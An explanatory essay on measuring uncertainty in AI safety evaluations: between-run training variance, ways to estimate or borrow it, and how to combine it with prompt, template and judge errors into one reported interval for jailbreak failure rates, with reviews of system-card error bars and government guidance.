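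5. Subtract that estimate from the first network's prediction.

The correction relies on the theory that very wide networks behave like linear models. Under that theory, the trained network's prediction at a new input x is

h(x) = s(x) + A(y − s),

where s(x) is the untrained network's output at x, s is the list of its outputs on the training inputs, and y is the list of labels. A is a linear map that is the same for every initialization. If the average untrained output is zero, the auxiliary network's labels are all zero, and its prediction is s(x) + A(0 − s). Subtracting this from h(x) leaves Ay, which doesn't depend on the initial weights.

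Huang and colleagues can compute an interval in two ways. They can split the data into two or more batches, fit a corrected network to each, and compute a t interval from the results. They can also use the cheap bootstrap, fitting one corrected network to the original data and another to each resample. Either method needs at least four trained networks.

They tested both methods on artificial regression problems with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training examples, building 100 intervals in each of 16 settings. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true value in 95% to 99% of cases with batches and in 97% to 100% with the cheap bootstrap. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout, which the weather study also used, covered it in 86% to 99% of cases. Coverage was lower in a few of the additional experiments.

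These conditions suit the theory well. The hidden layers had 32 units for every training example, so a data set of 1,024 examples required 32,768 units per layer. The theory also assumes squared error and training on all the data at every step until convergence. This leaves initialization as the only source of randomness, so the correction ignores variation from the order of the data. Huang, Lam and Zhang assumed in an earlier draft, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), that the effects of data and training randomness were uncorrelated. They later called this assumption too restrictive, so the simple model of V and W above may be too restrictive as well.

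The linear theory could fail for LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA adapters usually start with one of their two matrices at zero, so the model's initial outputs are the same for every seed. The auxiliary network's labels would then equal its own initial outputs, so it would learn nothing and the correction would be zero. Yet the Greek-reasoning models, which were LoRA fine-tunes, differed between seeds.

The method also targets the average prediction, whose failure rate can differ from that of a typical model. If half the networks narrowly comply with a prompt and the other half firmly refuse it, the averaged output is a refusal, but the networks' average failure rate is 50%.

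### Repeating only the post-training

Post-training takes much less compute than pretraining, so a developer can often repeat it. But these reruns don't measure the variance between pretraining runs, which was the larger part in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues.

The resulting interval can miss the full recipe's average far too often. If standard deviations are about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds, as in that study, a 95% t interval from five post-training reruns would cover the full recipe's average about 59% of the time. With 20 reruns, coverage would fall to about 28%, because the additional reruns narrow the interval around the average for one base model.

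The same interval is correct if the claim is only about that base model. A company that always starts from the same downloaded weights can treat them as part of its recipe and ignore how results would vary with another pretraining run. A researcher comparing pretraining data sets needs several base models, and can save compute by starting from public ones, as Chang and colleagues did.

A possible compromise is to repeat only the end of pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their training text, yet showed different refusal behavior after identical post-training. Training such branches would take little computing, but nobody appears to have compared the variation between them with the variation between full pretraining runs.

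### Changing several random factors at once

Sharing a base model is one case of a general problem that Bouthillier and colleagues analyze. Researchers often search for good settings, such as the learning rate, and can afford to do this only once. Every later run then shares any luck in that search. If single results have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

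σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ².

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ², so however many such runs you do, they can't estimate the average more precisely than 1/ρ independent runs would. For post-training reruns of one base model, ρ is about 0.63 based on the figures above, so even a thousand reruns would estimate the full recipe's average no better than 1.6 full runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing more of the other random factors in each run lowered ρ. This makes the average more precise because the runs share fewer random choices. Changing only the initial weights helped little. Even on the task where it helped most, 100 runs were about as good as two independent repetitions of the whole process, including the search for settings. Depending on the task, 100 runs were equivalent to 2 to 10 repetitions when only the data sample changed, and 2 to 100 when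 everything except the settings changed. A hundred runs took 21 hours with a single search, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search for each run.

Researchers have little basis for choosing in advance which single factor to vary. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, note that one earlier study found initialization to matter more than the order of the data, while Bouthillier and colleagues found the opposite. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents that operate a computer, crossing three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds. The seed's own effect accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and retesting a fixed checkpoint gave identical results. Three batches are too few to measure the effect of the data precisely, but changing only the seed would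 have given a misleading estimate of the variation between runs.

A developer who can do only five training runs should therefore vary the initial weights, the data order, and anything else the recipe leaves to chance across all five. The developer should also resample the training data, unless the claim is about the recipe with this exact data. But when everything varies at once, the developer can't tell which factor caused the spread.

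### Borrowing a variance from other models

The safest variance to borrow comes from similar recipes at the same model size. If a lab has trained several recipes K times each and is willing to assume that they all vary equally between runs, it can average their variances and add up their degrees of freedom. Chang and colleagues had three pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes, which gives 50 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.01. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the interval for one recipe's average is plus or minus 4.0 points. An evaluator with only that recipe's three runs would get plus or minus 7.6 points on average. A lab that trained ten recipes twice each would have ten degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.23, which is nearly as low.

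Borrowing a variance estimate from smaller models is riskier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and lower accuracy. None of the 40 smaller models behaved this way, so a variance estimated from them would have missed the problem.

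Simple statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, did help to identify the two bad runs. van der Wal and colleagues used these statistics to divide training into phases, and found that they could identify the bad runs at 410 million parameters using phases learned from models of 31 million parameters or more. But a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method is more useful for checking a nearly finished run than for deciding early whether to stop it.

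Variation between runs can either rise or fall with model size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to write code, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter ones. In Jordan's experiments, the larger version of BERT varied ten times as much as the smaller one. Variation also depends on the metric. For the 32-billion-parameter code models, the share of programs that exceeded time or memory limits had a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, well above that for overall accuracy. A variance from a capability benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one from a jailbreak test, even for models of the same size.

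Estimating variation from runs on less data has a similar problem. Zhan and colleagues trained small networks on 10 to 2,000 examples, 50 times at each size. For some methods, the variance between runs peaked at an intermediate size instead of falling steadily. At the peak on a bicycle rental data set, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average. Changing the training objective greatly reduced these peaks, so they may be specific to networks that predict their own error margins. Even so, a smooth curve fitted to a few small experiments can miss a region of high variance.

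The last option requires no new training. Developers usually save checkpoints during a run, and scores fluctuate from one to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this fluctuation could be used to estimate variation between runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the relative spread of scores over the last few checkpoints in a run correlated strongly with the spread between models with different initial weights (R² of 0.82) and between models with different data orders (0.86).

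An R² measures whether the benchmarks that vary more between checkpoints also vary more between seeds, and it would be just as high if new seeds caused three times as much variation as new checkpoints. Part of the relationship may come from benchmark size, since a benchmark with few questions gives noisy scores whether the seed or the checkpoint changes. Heineman and colleagues propose the method for finding noisy benchmarks, and it suits that purpose better than calculating a standard error.

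Late checkpoints also share nearly all of their training, so their spread doesn't include differences between runs that arise early in training. If the developer reduces the step size almost to zero, the last checkpoints will be nearly identical, however much a new run would differ. Heineman and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and coding, and no published study appears to have made the same comparison for refusals. Chang and colleagues' data would allow part of that comparison. Researchers could apply the same post-training to several late checkpoints from each pretraining run and compare the spread of their failure rates with the known spread between runs.

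### Cost and assumptions of each option

| Option | What it estimates | Extra training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| K full runs with a t interval | Recipe's average, or the next run's score | K − 1 full runs | Scores are roughly normal across runs |
| Cheap bootstrap | Training-data uncertainty | One or more full runs | Original and resampled estimates have normal errors of equal spread |
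| Auxiliary network | Training-data uncertainty without initialization noise | At least three more networks | The network is nearly linear in its weights |
| Repeated post-training | Average for one base model | K − 1 post-training runs | The base model is part of the recipe |
| Several factors changed at once | Recipe's average with settings chosen once | K − 1 full runs | The chosen settings suit every run |
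| Variance pooled over recipes | Variation between runs at the same size | At least one more run for some recipes | The recipes vary equally |
| Smaller models | Variation between runs at another size | Several small runs | Variance doesn't change with size |
| Late checkpoints | Which benchmarks are noisy | None | Noise late in a run is proportional to noise between runs |

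## Combining the sources of error in one reported result

An evaluator who has measured the variation between training runs, or borrowed an estimate of it, can combine it with the evaluation noise and report one interval for the training recipe. The calculation is short, but the evaluator has to know which sources of error each figure already includes.

### From one checkpoint to its recipe

Suppose a red team finds 60 failures in 400 prompts, a failure rate of 15%. If the prompts are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the Wald standard error for this checkpoint is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 11.5% to 18.5%.

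Now suppose a researcher uses the same 15% to estimate the average failure rate of the recipe. Nobody has run the recipe a second time, so the researcher borrows the standard deviation of 3.44 points from the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues. Variances add, so the standard error becomes

√(1.79² + 3.44²) ≈ 3.9 points,

and the interval runs from 7.4% to 22.6%, more than twice as wide as before. The borrowed figure comes from 1-billion-parameter models with an average failure rate of 53% on the judge's count. For a larger model that fails 15% of the time, it is only an illustration.

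### Adding templates and judge errors

Suppose that the red team built its prompts from 40 attack templates with 10 requests each, and that results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The usual approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which raises the checkpoint's standard error from 1.8 to 2.5 points.

The judge also makes mistakes, so people label another 200 responses to check it. They find that it wrongly flagged four responses and missed four failures. These errors cancel, so the corrected failure rate is still 15%, but a different 200 responses would have given a slightly different correction. The judge's error on a response is 1, −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the correction has a standard error of 0.2/√200, or 1.4 points. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the template, the correction's variance adds to the variances from the other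 sources of error.

This table shows each source's variance, in squared percentage points, for the original test and for two tests with ten times as many prompts:

| Source | 400 prompts, 40 templates | 4,000 prompts, same 40 templates | 4,000 prompts, 400 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses, if independent | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Extra from shared templates | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Judge audit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
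| Between runs (assumed) | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| **Standard error for the checkpoint** | 2.8 points | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| **Standard error for the recipe** | 4.5 points | 4.2 points | 3.8 points |

Extra prompts, especially from new templates, make the checkpoint's estimate more precise but do little for the recipe's. The evaluator needs more human labels to shrink the judge term, and using 800 instead of 200 would halve that term's standard error. The largest term, the between-run variance, shrinks only if the developer trains again. Three runs instead of one would reduce it from 11.8 to 3.9 and the recipe's standard error to about 3.5 points.

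Running each prompt several times reduces only the noise from inconsistent responses. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic set, and adding new questions would reduce it more on the table set.

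Even the 4.5 points leaves out training-data uncertainty, because Chang and colleagues trained all the runs of a recipe on the same data.

### Counting each source once

Researchers measure the variation between runs by testing several checkpoints, so the spread of the scores includes noise from those tests. The jailbreak study was large enough that removing this noise would lower the 3.44 points by only about 0.03, if the differences between models on separate prompts are independent.

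With smaller tests it matters more. Suppose a lab trains a recipe five times and tests each checkpoint on its own 400 independent prompts, and the five scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Evaluation noise accounts for 1.8 of those points, so the true failure rates vary with a standard deviation of about

√(3.9² − 1.8²) ≈ 3.5 points.

The correct standard error for a single run is the original 3.9, which already includes evaluation noise. Adding that noise again would give 4.3. A t interval computed from the five scores also needs no extra term for evaluation noise, because the noise already contributes to the spread of the scores.

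The calculation changes if every checkpoint gets the same prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts then raises all the scores together, so the spread between scores doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts. The evaluator should subtract from the spread only the noise that differs between checkpoints, and should add the shared error before making claims about other prompts.

A paired comparison gives the amount of noise to subtract from the variance between runs. Suppose two runs fail on 60 and 44 of the same 400 prompts, including 30 on which both fail. Their scores, 15% and 11%, have a variance of 8 squared points. The paired variance of their difference is 2.7, and half of that, about 1.4, is each run's share of the noise. Subtracting this share from 8 leaves 6.6, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs. Subtracting the full Wald variance, about 2.8, would remove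 too much and give a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

With so few runs, the subtraction can even give a negative variance. This means the evaluation noise is too large to detect whatever variation there is between runs, so it isn't evidence that the runs are identical.

Other sources are easy to count twice as well:

- The clustered standard error replaces the simple one, so the evaluator shouldn't add the two.
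- If the evaluator averages several responses to each prompt, the spread of those averages already includes the randomness of the responses.
- The judge's random mistakes are already part of the variation in its labels. The audit adds only the uncertainty of the correction.
- If the developer changed both the seed and the training data between runs, their spread already includes training-data uncertainty, so an influence-function estimate of the same thing would repeat it.

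### When a range is better than one interval

A single combined interval makes sense when someone has measured the variation between training runs, either for this recipe or for similar recipes at the same model size. The evaluator can then use a t multiplier to allow for the small number of runs. If the evaluator only assumes a value for the variation, the interval's 95% coverage depends on that assumption.

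Even a good measurement from another model doesn't settle what to assume here. If runs vary by the same 0.14 in log-odds as in the jailbreak study, the standard deviation at a 15% failure rate is only 1.8 points. If the percentage points carry over directly, it is 3.4. A larger model with different safety training could fall outside both figures. It is more honest to show how the result depends on the assumption:

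| Assumed standard deviation between runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (this checkpoint only) | 2.8 points | 9.4% to 20.6% |
| 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 8.5% to 21.5% |
| 3.4 points | 4.5 points | 6.3% to 23.7% |
| 5.0 points | 5.7 points | 3.7% to 26.3% |

Reported alone, the third interval would have a true coverage of about 99% if the actual standard deviation were 1.8 points, and 87% if it were 5.

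It can also help to start from the claim and work out how much variation between runs it allows. If a developer says that the recipe's average failure rate is below 25%, the upper limit supports this as long as the standard deviation between runs is under 4.2 points. Both ways of converting the jailbreak result give a standard deviation below that, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. A claim that the average is below 22% requires a standard deviation under 2.2 points, so whether the upper limit supports it depends on which conversion is right.

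An evaluator should also report a range when nobody has audited the judge. If the judge catches every failure but might wrongly flag between 0% and 5% of harmless responses, the corrected failure rate could be between 10.5% and 15%, before accounting for sampling error. Turning that range into a standard error would mean inventing a probability distribution for the judge's mistakes.

### Complaints about missing intervals

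*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a newsletter article, criticises AI companies for publishing single figures without intervals, even in tests for catastrophic risks. Gelman, a statistician, suggests training from several starting points to get a rough lower bound on the uncertainty from random steps in the computation. He notes that this misses a lot of uncertainty. For example, least-squares regression gives the same answer from every starting point, however little data it has. To capture more, he recommends modelling how the data arose or repeating the computation on different data sets.

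Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied in the comments on Gelman's blog. He blamed bad habits, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience, and said that OpenAI does measure error bars internally. He added that error bars can be confusing. A test might have 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 responses per question, all from one trained model, so even the sample size is ambiguous.

If that model were right 80% of the time, treating all 1,500 responses as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 points, while treating each question as one observation would give up to 3.3 points. A developer can resolve this ambiguity by stating what the error bar covers, but measuring the error internally doesn't help outside readers. A claim about the training recipe rests on one training run, and neither calculation includes the variation between runs.

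*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, also found that most evaluation reports gave only point estimates. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models did include simple confidence intervals, but argues that they were probably too narrow for reading tests, where many questions share a passage, and too wide for tests with fractional scores. He suggests printing the standard error beneath each score, along with the number of questions and, if they are grouped, the number of groups.

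### Error bars in a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes the models' abilities and risks and gives ± figures for many safety scores. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran these tests on the final snapshot of Fable 5.1, so the model's ± figures can't include variation between training runs.

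That is the right target for a decision to release those weights. The gap of 1.67 points is also larger than the two ± figures can easily explain, whether they are standard errors or 95% limits. But the gap is only weak evidence that Anthropic's newer training recipe produces less harmless models if failure rates vary between runs as much as they did in the jailbreak study. That study's standard deviation of 0.14 in log-odds would be about 0.7 points for Fable 5.1 and 0.5 for Opus 5. The gap would then be only 1.5 to 1.8 standard errors, depending on what the ± means. However, the 0.14 figure comes from much smaller models.

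Readers need to know what a ± means because evaluators follow different conventions. CAISI's error bars for GLM-5.2, for example, were one standard error. In the worked example, before accounting for clustering, 15% ± 1.8 points (one standard error) and 15% ± 3.5 points (a 95% confidence interval) describe the same data.

Some of Anthropic's figures show the problems with symmetric intervals near a limit. On harmful requests about child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), an interval that extends past 100%. Opus 5 scored 100% with no ± given.

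Anthropic also describes a new test of whether models will help with influence operations, which generates 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios. A confidence interval for that test should treat each scenario as a cluster. In another test, an automated attacker tries to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model to tighten the error bars. These runs repeat the attack on a finished model, so they reduce evaluation noise but do not measure how the result would vary if the model were trained again.

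The choice of what to test can matter more than any of these errors. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer website, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Anthropic also grades this test strictly. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, and a more lenient judge would have given a higher score.

### Official guidance

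Governments have started to publish advice on these calculations, most of it about capability tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance for language-model benchmarks that was open for comment until March 2026, and it includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In separate work on statistical models, NIST compared methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The usual standard error was valid for the wider population of similar questions but too large for the fixed benchmark. The regression approach mentioned earlier gave narrower intervals for the wider population but required more assumptions.

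The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the US, the UK and the European Union, has published advice for third-party evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running several trials per question, and checking automated judges against human labels. It also warns that responses can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests. But it excludes red-team tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and these produce most failure rates.

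NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings to keep separate data for the final result. It suggests 20% to 30% of the questions as a rule of thumb, but says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. If the red team in the worked example did this with its 400 prompts, it would have 80 to 120 left for the final result, and the simple standard error would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. Keeping the data separate prevents a biased score, so it is often worth the lost precision, but the red team should write more prompts to make up for it.

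The UK AI Security Institute's approach suits results with several layers. Luettgau and colleagues fit a Bayesian model in which responses belong to questions, questions to subject areas, and areas to broader domains. The model uses data from other groups to help estimate each one, which is useful when a group has fewer than 20 results. An evaluator with several checkpoints per recipe could add a layer for training runs. With only one checkpoint, the data would contain almost no information about the variance between runs, so that variance would come from the prior (the analyst's starting assumption). The model would still produce a single interval, but the evaluator would need to show how that interval changes under other priors.

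Luettgau and colleagues argue that if a developer sets a safety threshold of 25%, it makes little sense to regard a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They recommend basing the decision on the probability of being over the threshold. In the worked example, with a threshold of 20% and no strong prior belief about the failure rate, that probability is about 4% for this checkpoint. For the recipe's average, it is about 7% if the standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points, and 13% if it is 3.4.
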